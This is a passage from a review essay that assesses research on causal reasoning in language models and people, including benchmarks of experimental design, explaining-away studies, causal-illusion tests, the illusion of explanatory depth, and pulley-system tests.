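*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can separate direct causes from indirect ones. The agent has to find the direct causes of an outcome and estimate how strong each one is. Each observation uses some of its budget, and each experiment, in which it can fix several variables at once, uses more. The default budget is large enough that a simple procedure, which ran one controlled experiment per candidate and applied a standard significance test, found exactly the right causes in 299 of 300 trials.

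The study covered 13 models and 3,802 episodes. For each wrong answer about a candidate, the researchers checked whether the agent had never tested it, had tested it without controls, had used too few samples, had left conflicting results unresolved, or had misread adequate evidence. They attribute 94.5% of the errors to experimental design rather than inference.

That figure does not mean the agents would have interpreted good evidence correctly 94.5% of the time. The method attributes each error to the first step that went wrong, and an agent that never tested a variable had no results to misread. The method also counts a variable as never tested if the agent judged it by analyzing observations instead of running an experiment. But observations can reveal direct causes in these systems because no variable is hidden, so some of the errors attributed to poor design may have been faulty inferences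 from observations.

In a smaller experiment that separates the two better, Liu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 ready-made data from one experiment on each candidate cause. The model named exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 systems when the experiments held the other variables fixed, but in 9 of 15 when those variables were free to respond, although it could then have run more experiments itself. The first result shows that the model could usually infer direct causes from suitable evidence.

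The second result is harder to classify because the drop may reflect a failure to combine evidence as well as a lack of it. As in the chain from A to B to Y, uncontrolled experiments on every variable can reveal a linear system's direct effects if the measurements are precise enough. A model that represented the whole system could have subtracted the indirect effects. With only 15 systems, the size of the drop is also uncertain.

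Uncontrolled tests accounted for 44% of the errors in systems where some variables acted through others, but only 1% in systems where none did. We would expect this from the chain, since holding other variables fixed makes a difference only if they carry some of the effect.

Liu and colleagues then tried several ways to help the agents:

| Change | Effect on finding exactly the right causes | Effect on experiments |
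|---|---|---|
| A budget 125 times as large | Rose from 17% to 78% | Still no controlled experiment in 85% of episodes |
| Basic statistical tools | At the smallest budget, better than the largest budget without tools | Still few controlled experiments |
| Tools for checking causal structure | Little change | Little change |
| A limit on the size of each purchase | Rose from 21% to 64% | Episodes with a controlled experiment rose from 22% to 73% |

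With more money, the agents tested every candidate but still rarely held the others fixed while testing one. The statistical tools helped them learn more from cheap observations. The purchase limit that worked best was close to the number of samples needed for a conclusive test, so the limit in effect set the sample size for the agent.

The researchers also gave a five-step procedure to three models that had never run a controlled experiment on their own. The models then ran between 2.7 and 4.5 controlled experiments per episode and found exactly the right causes in 87%, 73% and 40% of cases. GPT-6 Astra, which needed no instructions, succeeded every time. Liu and colleagues conclude that instructions can produce the behavior but not the capability. But two other models that ran controlled experiments unprompted reached only 60% and 53%. At least for the instructed models that reached 87%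 and 73%, the main difficulty seems to have been deciding to run the right experiment, not representing a direct effect.

### Learning from someone else's experiments

GPT-5-mini also predicted better with the crystals when Yang and colleagues gave it well-chosen sequences of interventions. Its share of correct predictions rose from 48% to 90% on four-variable systems and from 24% to 44% on six-variable ones, so poor experiments had evidently caused many of its wrong predictions. But its F1 for the whole graph fell slightly, from 0.79 to 0.73 on four-variable systems and from 0.63 to 0.57 on six-variable ones. Yang and colleagues infer that a model gains something from choosing experiments that it doesn't gain from only reading the results.

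An earlier study, *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (Geng, Arumugam and colleagues, 2025), found a similar benefit when GPT-4o tried to identify hidden computer programs, artificial languages and equations. The model did better when it could choose inputs and see the outputs than when it received random examples. A second run of the model, given the inputs the first run had chosen and their outputs, did less well than the first. The adults in Samiei and colleagues' experiment showed the same pattern.

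The cause of the difference is uncertain because the second run also lacked the written analysis that had accompanied each choice. GPT-4o may have benefited from stating and revising its hypotheses rather than from choosing the experiments. Its experiments were also not especially informative, since a Bayesian program did not consistently learn more from them than from random examples.

### An algorithm and a random guesser

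Agents can also be compared with methods that use no language model. In *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026) generated linear systems of four to seven variables and gave agents 15 to 50 observations and a few interventions. Each intervention fixed a variable instead of shifting it. The agents had to submit the full causal graph.

| Method | F1 for arrows with the right direction |
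|---|---|
| PC algorithm with a simple rule for choosing interventions | 42.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.7% |
| Random graphs | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.9% |

The PC algorithm, a standard method from the 1990s, removes the link between two variables if they become independent once others are taken into account, then works out the directions of as many remaining links as it can. This test then applied a simple rule of intervening on the variable with the most undirected links and checking which of its neighbors changed.

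Random graphs scored so well because the true graphs had many arrows. At the easiest level, five of the six pairs of variables are linked, so an arrow with randomly chosen endpoints and direction has a 5/12 (42%) chance of being correct. In the seven-variable systems, which link 9 of 21 pairs, the chance is 21%. The random score fell to 16.9% when Deb and colleagues generated sparser graphs, but they had not yet tested the language models on those.

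Sonnet 4.6 did no better with interventions than from observations alone, where it scored 36.1%. It had to work from a table of raw numbers and could not write code, so some of its errors may have been in arithmetic. But tools for calculating correlations and testing independence did not help. Models that had them ran more statistical tests, intervened less and left more arrows without a direction. Similar tools helped in Causal Discovery Bench, perhaps because good statistics on observations can identify direct causes in that benchmark, whereas Deb and colleagues' task often requires an intervention to determine an arrow's direction.

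Deb and colleagues describe their results as an audit of the benchmark rather than a verdict on language models. They tested two models with one style of prompt each, on only eight systems per difficulty level. The systems also meet the assumptions of the PC algorithm, which gives the algorithm an advantage. Even so, Sonnet 4.6 beat it on the two levels with the fewest and noisiest data. Its low overall score supports the narrow conclusion that an older model reading raw data was a poor substitute for a specialized algorithm.

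### Misleading records

The tests so far usually give the agent a fair sample of records. *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead has agents design drones and, in many scenarios, shows them damage reports only from drones that survive. In one scenario, a working antenna emits signals that help the enemy find the drone, so drones with broken antennas are more likely to return. Most survivors therefore have damaged antennas. An agent that takes this damage as a reason to strengthen the antenna lowers the drone's chance of returning.

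The best of 30 models, Claude Opus 4.5, achieved a survival rate of 68%, compared with 49–53% for default, random or uniformly strong designs and 78–85% for the best possible designs. Graders gave credit for causal reasoning in only 5–7% of sessions. This figure is less reliable than the survival rate because the graders were other language models that agreed only moderately on the causal criteria, and they graded a short written report, which may leave out some of what the agent understood.

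The designs provide evidence that does not depend on the graders. In about 10% of the antenna sessions, agents found a suitably weak antenna and then submitted a strong one. Among designs that had a survival rate of 75–85% in small trials, those with a good causal explanation later did 3 points better on average in the final test, while the others did 4.5 points worse. We would expect this if some agents had found the mechanism and others had been lucky in a small sample. But the comparison is observational, and more capable models may write both better reports and better designs.

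### The newest models

The most recent test, *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026), includes several of the current leading models. It allowed agents 15 experiments to repair a simulated production system, such as a greenhouse or a data center, with about 25 controls. The controls had realistic names and units, but the program assigned their causal roles at random, so knowing how real greenhouses work helped little and could mislead. To pass, an agent had to recommend a repair that achieved at least 90% of the best possible improvement and give a mostly correct account of the causes.

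GPT-6 Astra passed in 43% of the systems, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Averaged over the nine kinds of system, GPT-6 Astra's repairs worked about 53% of the time, so in roughly one case in ten it found a working repair but gave an inadequate causal account. This is direct evidence that a model can fix a system without adequately explaining it, but the gap is much smaller than the drone results suggest.

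Results varied greatly with the causal structure:

| What the repair requires | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the one setting that reaches a hidden cause | 83% | 61% | 65% |
| Changing a control in the direction opposite to what the records suggest | 56% | 39% | 38% |
| Combining two controls that work mainly together | 61% | 50% | 3% |
| Repairing two independent causes | 6% | 0% | 2% |

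In the second row, the observed association has the wrong sign, so the task resembles the difference between seeing and doing. GPT-6 Astra overcame this more than half the time. The third row resembles a conjunctive rule, and the models' results on it differed enormously. In the fourth row, an agent that repairs only one of the two causes sees an improvement but does not pass, and no model reliably found the other cause.

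Chen and colleagues also traced where each investigation failed. Most of the models with downloadable weights separately tested a control that acted on the cause in fewer than half of the systems. The strongest models usually tested the right controls but often missed the amount or combination that worked. Agents that tried a working repair almost always recommended it, so agents mostly failed because they never tried one. Limited memory may have contributed to these failures, because an agent saw earlier results only if it had written them in its notes or analyzed the stored data again.

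In a second part of the test, the question specified the causal comparison or decision, and the agent only had to obtain and use the evidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered up to 90% of the main questions correctly, although it passed fewer than 4% of the repair tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored between 41% and 77%, depending on the software that organized its work. The order of the models nearly reverses between the two parts, so neither score can be treated as a measure of general ability to reason about causes.

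### Writing the causal model down

If agents fail because they lose track of evidence or run uninformative experiments, a program could take over those jobs and leave the language model to suggest mechanisms. Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, built such a system with GPT-5.6 Luna:

1. The language model writes candidate mechanisms as equations that a computer can run.
2. A program fits each candidate to the data and gives more weight to those that fit well without too many adjustable parameters.
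3. The program chooses an experiment on which the leading candidates disagree.
4. If even the best candidate predicts badly, the language model sees the results and proposes new ones.

Murphy tested the system on simulated chemical reactions, nerve cells and patients with diabetes. The system predicted the results of new interventions more accurately than GPT-5.6 Luna, which read the data and answered directly. The system was still more accurate when GPT-5.6 Luna received the data from the system's own experiments, so its advantage did not come only from better data.

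GPT-5.6 Luna had written many of the candidate mechanisms itself, so that comparison doesn't show that it was unable to represent them. It was evidently worse at estimating their parameters and calculating the results without a program. The system also had more numerical computation, and Murphy gave it a starting set of standard mechanisms in some of the tests. The variables had their real names too, so the model could draw on its knowledge of chemistry and physiology.

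In *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, Roy and Parbhoo (2026) make the stronger claim that ordinary training methods cannot teach a model to separate causal graphs with nearly identical statistics. In their system, a language model proposes graphs and answers yes-or-no questions about what interventions would do, and a Bayesian program uses the answers to choose a graph. The system runs no actual experiments, so the answers can be no better than the model's existing knowledge and reasoning.

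The evidence for their claim is weak. The correct answer to every question in their large new test is "no", so a program that always said no would get a perfect score. A chain, V₁ → V₂ → V₃, and a fork, V₁ ← V₂ → V₃, imply the same pattern of correlations, as in the ambiguous Corr2Cause problems, but their main example treats the two as distinguishable from correlations. A language model's failure to tell them apart would therefore not be a defect.

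Murphy's system did run experiments, in simulation, but its score does not depend on finding the true mechanism either. In one chemical example, its equation was the correct law multiplied by three unnecessary factors, yet it predicted new experiments accurately enough to pass the prediction test. In another, the true reaction rate kept rising with the concentration of an ingredient, but the system's equation made it level off. That equation failed the test, and a rival method whose formula was closer to the true one passed.

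## Do models weigh causes and evidence as a causal model requires?

An agent that designs its own experiments can fail because of poor designs, even if it would have reasoned well from better evidence. Psychologists avoid this problem by stating the causal structure outright, describing what happened on one occasion, and asking how likely another event is. The person or language model only has to work out what the stated structure implies.

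### Two causes of one effect

Most of these studies use a collider, a structure in which two independent causes each have an arrow to the same effect. In *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence*, Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020) invented a disease called Ling fever, which people catch from several kinds of mosquito. The graph for just two kinds, Reb and Mar, is Reb bite → fever ← Mar bite.

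The usual assumption is that each cause has its own separate chance of producing the effect. The effect then fails to occur only if every cause fails to produce it, which gives the leaky noisy-OR formula:

P(E | C₁, C₂) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)^C₁ (1 − m₂)^C₂

C₁ and C₂ are each 1 when its cause is present and 0 when it is absent. The strengths m₁ and m₂ are the probabilities that each cause, when present, produces the effect. The leak b is the probability that an unmentioned cause produces it. With strengths of 1 and a leak of 0, the formula becomes the disjunctive rule of the blicket detector.

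Suppose each kind of bite has a prior probability of 0.5 and a strength of 0.8, and the leak is 0.1. The probability of fever is 0.1 with no bites, 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.82 with one, and 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.964 with both. The four combinations of bites were equally likely beforehand, so once a patient has fever, their probabilities are in proportion to these numbers:

P(Reb | fever) = (0.82 + 0.964) / (0.1 + 0.82 + 0.82 + 0.964) = 0.66.

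If a test then reveals a Mar bite, only two combinations remain:

P(Reb | fever, Mar) = 0.964 / (0.82 + 0.964) = 0.54.

The Mar bite accounts for the fever, so a Reb bite becomes less likely. This drop in probability is called explaining away. If the test had ruled out a Mar bite, the probability of a Reb bite would have risen to 0.82 / (0.1 + 0.82) = 0.89.

Explaining away is a good test because simple association favors the opposite inference. Mar bites and Reb bites are both associated with fever, so someone who knew only these associations might take a Mar bite as further evidence of a Reb bite.

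A causal model does not always require explaining away, however. As Cruz and colleagues point out, if the patient has no fever, finding one kind of bite does not change the probability of the other under the noisy-OR formula. If the two mosquitoes rarely bite but nearly always bite together, finding a Mar bite can even make a Reb bite more likely. And under a conjunctive rule, where fever requires both bites, the fever alone would prove that both had occurred (assuming no leak), so finding one would not change the probability of the other.

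### Two human errors

In 2017, Bob Rehder and Michael Waldmann published the human experiment that researchers later adapted for language models. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) describes the materials. Forty-eight undergraduates read about colliders in economics, sociology or weather. One story said that high urbanization and low interest in religion each cause high social mobility, and briefly explained why. Other students read versions that swapped high and low for some of the variables, to keep background knowledge from favoring one answer. The students then answered 11 questions on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column applies the same questions to the fever example.

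| Question | What the student knows | Answers in the fever example |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is the effect? | Neither cause, one cause or both causes are present | 0.10, 0.82, 0.96 |
| How likely is one cause? | The other cause is present or absent | 0.50, 0.50 |
| How likely is one cause, given that the effect occurred? | The other cause is present, unknown or absent | 0.54, 0.66, 0.89 |
| How likely is one cause, given that the effect did not occur? | The other cause is present, unknown or absent | 0.17, 0.17, 0.17 |

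The students correctly judged the effect to be more likely when more causes were present, but their judgments differed from the causal model in two ways. First, their explaining away was weak. When the effect had occurred, their probability for one cause was only about 0.1 higher if the other cause was absent than if it was present. In the fever example, the difference is 0.35. Second, when they knew nothing about the effect, they judged one cause to be more likely if the other was present. Psychologists call this a Markov violation, because in a causal model with independent causes, the probability of one cause is the same whether or not the other is present.

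Weak explaining away is not always an error. The stories didn't specify the causes' strengths or the leak, and with strengths of 0.5 and a leak of 0.4, the noisy-OR formula gives a difference of only 0.09. But the students' other answers imply stronger causes. Dettki and colleagues fitted a similar causal model to those answers, and its average parameters imply a difference of about 0.18, roughly twice what the students showed. The Markov violation is harder to justify. No choice of priors, strengths or leak can make independent causes depend on each other, so a student would have to assume something the story doesn't mention, such as a hidden factor that influences both.

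The students may have made these errors despite having a causal model. In 2020 Davis and Rehder proposed that people have the right model but consult it by imagining only a few cases. They start from a case in which everything is present or everything is absent, then change one variable at a time. Over a long run, the imagined cases would occur in the right proportions, but a short run contains too many in which the causes are both present or both absent. This makes the causes seem linked and weakens explaining away. Dettki and colleagues found that this theory fit the students' answers slightly better than exact calculation did, with an average of about four imagined cases.

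### The same questions for more than 20 models

Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, put the 11 questions to more than 20 language models. They varied three things:

- The variables had either their original names or random strings of ten characters, such as "u8jzPde0Ig".
- Some prompts included irrelevant text, either filler Latin or sentences from one of the other stories.
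- The model had to give either a number alone or step-by-step reasoning followed by a number.

Unlike CLadder's questions, these stories don't state the probabilities needed to calculate an answer, so a model that answers 60 and one that answers 90 may both be reasoning correctly from different assumptions. The researchers therefore looked for one set of values for the priors, strengths and leak that would reproduce all of a model's answers. They also fitted the values to ten questions and checked how well they predicted the model's answer to the eleventh.

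The fitted strengths show how reliably a model treats the stated causes as producing the effect, and the leak shows how often it treats unmentioned factors as producing it. Dettki and colleagues subtracted the leak from the average strength to get a single score, which is high when a model treats the stated causes as nearly always sufficient and as almost the only ones. Most models scored higher than the students, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the maximum of 1.

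Most models also avoided both human errors. *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025) reports that 27 of 30 models and settings explained away, 24 of them more strongly than people. OpenAI's o3 did so clearly and treated the causes as independent. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did neither when answering with only a number. Models that explained away strongly and kept the causes independent had fitted leaks of at most 0.1 and strengths of 0.75 to 0.99. The others had leaks of 0.15 to 0.62 and strengths of 0.25 to 0.82. With high leaks and low strengths in these ranges, a causal model would hardly explain away at all, so weak explaining away alone is poor evidence against these models, and their Markov violations are better evidence.

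When random strings replace the names, models cannot use what they know about cities or religion. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave nearly the same pattern of answers in all eight combinations of conditions, so it was not relying on that knowledge. When the prompt contained irrelevant text, many other models explained away less. Markov violations also became more common, though still less common than among the students. Step-by-step reasoning largely restored explaining away and made Flash-Lite much more consistent across conditions.

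The comparison between direct and step-by-step answers is harder to interpret for reasoning models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, because they can still reason out of the user's sight when asked for only a number. This may be why the instruction made little difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The results also do not show that models resist distraction better than people do, because no students answered the versions with random names or irrelevant text.

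### A causal model or a learned formula?

Dettki and colleagues describe most models as more "rule-like" than people, based partly on how well a fitted causal model predicts held-out answers. On this measure, where 1 is perfect, people scored 0.937 and the best model scored 0.99. The measure is not very demanding. People scored high despite their Markov violations, so a reasoner can do well on it while partly ignoring the causal structure.

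Strong explaining away is more informative, but a model may need very little causal knowledge to produce it. With strengths near 1 and a leak near 0, a model can answer by elimination. If the effect occurred and the other cause was absent, this cause must have been present. The prompt with random names also stated that each cause could bring about the effect independently. This structure would be easy for a model with the disjunctive bias seen in the blicket studies.

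Colliders are also standard material in textbooks on probability and causation. Random names prevent a model from recalling a particular story but not from recognizing the general form of the problem. A learned formula can still be part of causal knowledge if the model applies it only to causal structures it fits. These studies can't test whether models do this because every question used the same graph.

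Reversing the arrows would test whether a language model uses their direction. If a fever caused both a rash and a cough, a patient with a rash would be more likely to have a cough, because the rash suggests a fever. Once a doctor knew that the patient had the fever, the rash would provide no further information about the cough. In a collider, by contrast, the causes are independent at first and become linked once the effect is known. People's two errors therefore move their answers partway toward those that would be right if the arrows were reversed. A language model that explained away in the collider but not in the reversed graph would be using the direction of the arrows, while one that explained away in both would be misapplying a formula.

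The 11 questions also concern only observations, the first of Pearl's levels. If a doctor induced Ling fever with an injection, the fever would no longer be evidence of a mosquito bite, and the probability of a Reb bite would stay at 0.5. A model could answer all 11 questions perfectly and still fail to distinguish observing an event from causing it.

Human-like errors do not prove that a language model lacks causal knowledge either. They could come from associations, from imitating human judgments, or from a correct causal model that the language model applies with too little reasoning. Flash-Lite's improvement with step-by-step reasoning fits the last explanation, but writing out the steps may also have led it to use a method it would not otherwise have used.

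Avoiding the human errors can also lead to a wrong answer. Suppose a patient has Ling fever and no Mar bite. A reasoner who assumes the fever has no unmentioned causes concludes that a Reb bite is certain. If such causes produce the fever 30% of the time, the right probability is only 0.74 (with the same priors and strengths as before). Dettki and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts did not say whether to consider unmentioned causes. The students may have allowed for them because everyday life usually requires it. If so, some of the difference between people and models comes from how they read the question.

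### Judging a cause from records

In another kind of test, the reader knows which variable might be the cause and has to judge from a list of cases whether it has any effect. Psychologists measure the evidence with a quantity called delta-P:

ΔP = P(outcome | cause present) − P(outcome | cause absent).

If the cause combines with other influences according to the noisy-OR formula, and nothing affects both the cause and the outcome, then ΔP = (1 − b)m. ΔP is then zero only if the cause has no strength or the outcome always occurs even without it.

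For *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025), Carro, Mester and colleagues generated 1,000 lists of 20 to 100 patients, each list with a ΔP of zero. In one example, 26 patients took a medicine and 13 recovered, while six did not take it and three recovered. Half of each group recovered, so ΔP = 13/26 − 3/6 = 0. People often see an effect in such data, which psychologists call a causal illusion. *Two base rates, two weights* (2026) notes that people tend to judge the link as stronger when the cause or the outcome is common. The cause was common in this example, where about four in five patients took the medicine.

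The researchers asked three models from 2024 to rate the treatment from 0 ("non-effective") through 50 ("quite effective") to 100 ("totally effective").

| Model | Median rating | Share of answers that were 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.7 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45 | 20.5% |

Carro and colleagues conclude that the models reproduce causal language without understanding causation, but the study's design makes that hard to infer. The models had to reply with only a number, so they could not write out the four counts needed to calculate ΔP. The wording may also have led them to report how often treated patients recovered, which in the example above would give a rating of 50. The researchers also suggest that the models may avoid extreme ratings, which would make them less likely to answer zero, the only answer counted as correct.

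Zero is not always the best answer to these records, either. Six untreated patients are too few to rule out a real benefit. The scale also has no negative values, so a reader who thinks the drug might help or harm can express only the possible benefit. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, a 2026 review, notes that prior beliefs affect causal judgments when samples are finite, and that seeing a correlation in such data is not necessarily irrational. Doctors' choices of whom to treat can also hide a real effect, as in the earlier example with four kinds of patient.

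These objections could justify a low or middling rating, but not ratings as high as GPT-4o-mini's, which typically put useless treatments halfway between "quite" and "totally" effective and were never zero. Familiarity with real drugs does not explain the ratings, since the models, if anything, rated invented and unnamed treatments slightly higher than real ones.

The same three models were less prone to causal claims when they wrote freely. In an earlier paper, Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024) asked the models to write news headlines for research abstracts that reported spurious correlations. When writing as journalists, Claude 3.5 Sonnet implied causation in 17.5% of its headlines and GPT-4o-mini in 35.4%. The paper cites a 22% rate of exaggeration in press releases written by people. The rating and headline tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the contrast between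 their results suggests that the rating scale may have inflated the illusion.

The closest test of newer models is *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026), which compared nine models with 100 people per task. One task described 18 good and eight bad acts by members of one community, and nine good and four bad acts by members of a smaller one. The proportions are the same, but GPT-5.2 chose a teammate from the smaller community 12% of the time and GPT-5 13%, compared with 46% for people. In a similar choice between two companies, GPT-5.2 picked the smaller one 43% of the time, close to the 40% for people, while GPT-5 picked it 9% of the time.

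Mai and colleagues treat any percentage significantly below 50% as a sign of an illusion. But the larger community has the longer record, which is a sensible reason to prefer it when the proportions are equal. Even a very slight preference could make a model choose the same way nearly every time, so the percentages are a poor measure of how strong an association it inferred. Better evidence comes from a control condition in which the larger community had a slightly lower proportion of good acts (16 of 24 against nine of 13). GPT-5.2 still chose it 69% of the time. When the amounts of evidence were equal and the gap in proportions was wider, it usually chose the better group, so it could use proportions.

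The third task tested causal judgments directly. Participants read two ambiguous stories, one of them about a coworker's burst of emails and a promotion, and rated how strongly the events were connected from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning "uncertain". People averaged 4.34, GPT-5 5.54 and GPT-5.2 6.24. Models gave lower ratings when asked to reason step by step, but their ratings were still 11% above the human level on average.

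The stories made a connection plausible, so the midpoint is not necessarily the right answer. The researchers therefore also tested versions with clearer evidence. GPT-5.2's average rating fell to 2.55 when the supposed effect came first, for example when the promotion decision preceded the emails. It rose to 6.98 when records showed that the coworker had influenced the promotion committee. GPT-5.2 therefore took account of the order of events and direct evidence, but rated a merely suggestive coincidence almost as highly as a documented cause.

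## Can models explain how a device works and then use the explanation?

Many people know that pulling the slider closes a zipper but not how it works. The tests so far have mostly been about whether one thing causes another and how strongly. Knowing a mechanism also means knowing the steps between cause and effect, and people often think they know these steps when they don't.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

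In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil compared how well people thought they understood everyday things with how well they could explain them. Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, describe the procedure, which had five steps:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood 48 items, including a zipper and a can opener.
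3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of the items, then rated their understanding again.
4. They answered a question about each of the four that required knowledge of the mechanism, and gave another rating.
5. They read an expert's explanation and rated themselves once more.

People rated their understanding of the items lower after trying to explain them. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth, and in two of their experiments it was about half a standard deviation. The illusion was much weaker for facts, such as national capitals, and for movie plots. It was absent for procedures, such as how to cook pasta, so general overconfidence does not explain it.

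The first rating may be too high partly because the question is ambiguous. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone pairing a phone with a Bluetooth speaker, who asks "How does this work?" and wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, repeated the procedure with 83 students, using a zipper and a hand air pump. Some students rated their general understanding, as in the original, and others rated their understanding of the physical workings. In the second group, the illusion disappeared for the pump and shrank for the zipper. The groups were small, so a slight illusion may have remained, but much of the original effect seems to come from mistaking knowledge of what a device does for knowledge of how it does it.

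A drop in someone's rating of their own understanding also doesn't prove that they found a gap in that explanation. In three experiments, *Broad effects of shallow understanding* found that explaining one thing, such as a zipper, lowered people's ratings of how well they understood unrelated things, such as how snow forms. Trying to explain anything may make people more cautious.

### Drawing a bicycle

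In 2006, a psychologist at the University of Liverpool tested people's understanding more directly. Participants added the pedals, the chain and the missing parts of the frame to an incomplete sketch of a bicycle. For each part, they then chose which of four pictures showed it in the correct position. This second task showed whether mistakes came only from poor drawing. The study counted only errors that would seriously impair a bicycle.

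| Participants | At least one error in the drawing | At least one error in choosing pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 81 people, most of whom rarely or never cycled | 44% | 40% |
| 68 cycling experts | 9% | 13% |
| 58 non-experts who could look at a real bicycle | 16% | 12% |

The most common mistake was to run the chain around both wheels, where it would have to stretch whenever the rider turned the handlebars. Other people joined the two wheels with a rigid frame, which would make steering impossible. Another 94 non-experts were told in advance to think about what the pedals, chain and frame do, but this did not reduce their errors. Self-ratings correlated only moderately with performance, with absolute values of about 0.3 to 0.5.

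Nearly all of these people had learned to ride a bicycle. Riders need to know that pushing the pedals moves the bicycle forward, but they don't need to know how the movement reaches the back wheel. If they do need to know, they can usually look at the bicycle. A language model cannot ride a bicycle, but its training data probably included many descriptions of how one works.

### What carries over to a language model

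A language model's ratings of its own understanding tell us little unless they track what it can do. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models tried to match written answers to their authors' ages. DeepSeek V4 was the least accurate model and the most confident. After seeing the correct matches, it also diagnosed its own mistakes most readily, referring to stereotypes in 68 of 114 sessions. The task did not involve devices, but the result suggests that neither confidence nor fluent self-criticism is a reliable guide to a model's judgment.

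A good written explanation is weak evidence too, since many websites explain how a zipper works. Floridi and colleagues give the example of a car that won't start on a cold morning. A language model may suggest a weak battery, as a mechanic might, but that answer doesn't show whether it knows how a car starts. A better test would add that the starter motor is turning the engine at its normal speed. A weak battery would slow the starter, so the fault is probably elsewhere, such as in the fuel supply.

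Rozenblit and Keil's fourth step serves this purpose. For the air pump, Silk-Eglit and Kurtz asked how pulling the handle causes air to enter the chamber. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) points out that an explanation effectively answers many similar questions that nobody has asked. Similarly, according to Wilkenfeld et al., we can expect a person with a deeper explanation to answer a wider range of questions. Researchers can therefore test a language model's explanation by asking the model some of those questions.

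No published study appears to have taken a language model through the whole procedure. In *ChatGPT and the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, Elsayed and Verheyen (2024) instead asked students to explain one. After describing how ChatGPT produces its responses, 80 students rated their understanding of it lower than before. Another 90 students read a warning about using ChatGPT for assignments, and their ratings rose. Other researchers have given language models parts of the procedure or similar tasks.

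### Pulleys

The closest evidence about mechanical devices comes from pulleys, which psychologists have long used to study how people reason about machines. A pulley system's mechanical advantage is the factor by which it reduces the force needed to lift a load. With an advantage of 2, a person pulls half as hard but pulls twice as much rope.

In a simple system with one rope, the mechanical advantage equals the number of sections of rope that hold up the load. A single pulley fixed to the ceiling only changes the direction of the pull. One section holds the load, so the advantage is 1. If the pulley hangs in a loop of the rope and carries the load, two sections share the weight and the advantage is 2. Each system has one pulley, so counting pulleys would give the same answer for both.

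Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLM world models are mental*, asked GPT-4, GPT-4 with vision, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus to work out the mechanical advantage of 30 pulley systems. The models read the code for drawing each diagram, with a separate block for every rope, pulley and support, and never saw the pictures. Some systems had extra pulleys that only redirected the rope, and each diagram could include unconnected parts as a distraction. The researchers also varied features that don't affect the answer, such as the thickness of the rope.

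The true mechanical advantage was always a whole number from 1 to 5, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The models were exactly right in 23% to 26% of trials. Their estimates rose with the number of pulleys and were mostly unaffected by irrelevant features. When Robertson and Wolff controlled for the number of pulleys and other features, only GPT-4o's estimates rose with the true advantage. The other three models had apparently relied on the rule of thumb that more pulleys mean a greater advantage. That is usually true, but the rule fails when a pulley only redirects the rope.

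The models' small lead over chance is weak evidence of any further knowledge. Each model completed about 4,000 trials, but these were repetitions of the same 30 systems with irrelevant changes. Counting pulleys probably gives the right answer for some of the 30, which could account for a few percentage points.

In a second experiment, the models compared a working system with a random jumble of the same parts and had to choose the one with the greater advantage. They chose the working system 81% of the time on average, with an F1 of 0.8. Claude 3 Opus did best, at 92%, but the working system was on the right in 110 of its 150 trials, and the model was more accurate when it was there. Weighting both sides equally lowers its score to 87%. Even when the models chose correctly, their explanations were often wrong. In one case, GPT-4 justified a correct choice by claiming that the working system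 had more pulleys, but both had three.

A jumble of parts can look wrong even to someone who doesn't know how pulleys work. The third experiment therefore paired each working system with one in which the parts were connected but pulling the rope put no force on the weight. GPT-4o chose the working system in 55% of 300 trials and Claude 3 Opus in 46%. If GPT-4o had understood some pairs, it should have chosen correctly on them whichever side the working system was on. But its scores with the working system on the left and on the right were slightly negatively correlated, so it probably beat chance by luck.

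### Was the pulley test fair?

Robertson and Wolff counted any answer that the two systems were equal as wrong, which is reasonable because only one of them could lift the weight. But a model that sometimes guessed "equal" would then score below 50%, so 50% is not quite the right baseline for guessing.

The scoring also seems to have lowered GPT-4o's reported F1 of 0.46, which is based on a precision of 0.40. In a balanced test with only "left" and "right" as categories, a model that is right more than half the time cannot have a precision below 0.5. The calculation probably included "equal" as a third category with a precision of zero. Without it, GPT-4o's precision would be about 0.6. The F1 therefore exaggerates how badly the model did, although the result from swapping sides is still evidence against real understanding.

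The wording of the third experiment may also have misled the models. They were asked which system would move the block with less force, which implies that both would move it. A clearer question would have been whether pulling the rope would move the block at all. Finally, a model may know how ropes transmit force but lose track of where each rope ends in the code. Robertson and Wolff did not test people on the same code, so we don't know how hard it is to read.

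With these reservations, the experiment shows that two models from 2024 could not reliably work out from a written diagram whether a force would reach the weight. The leading models of December 2026 are much more capable and might do much better.

### Gears, levers and liquids

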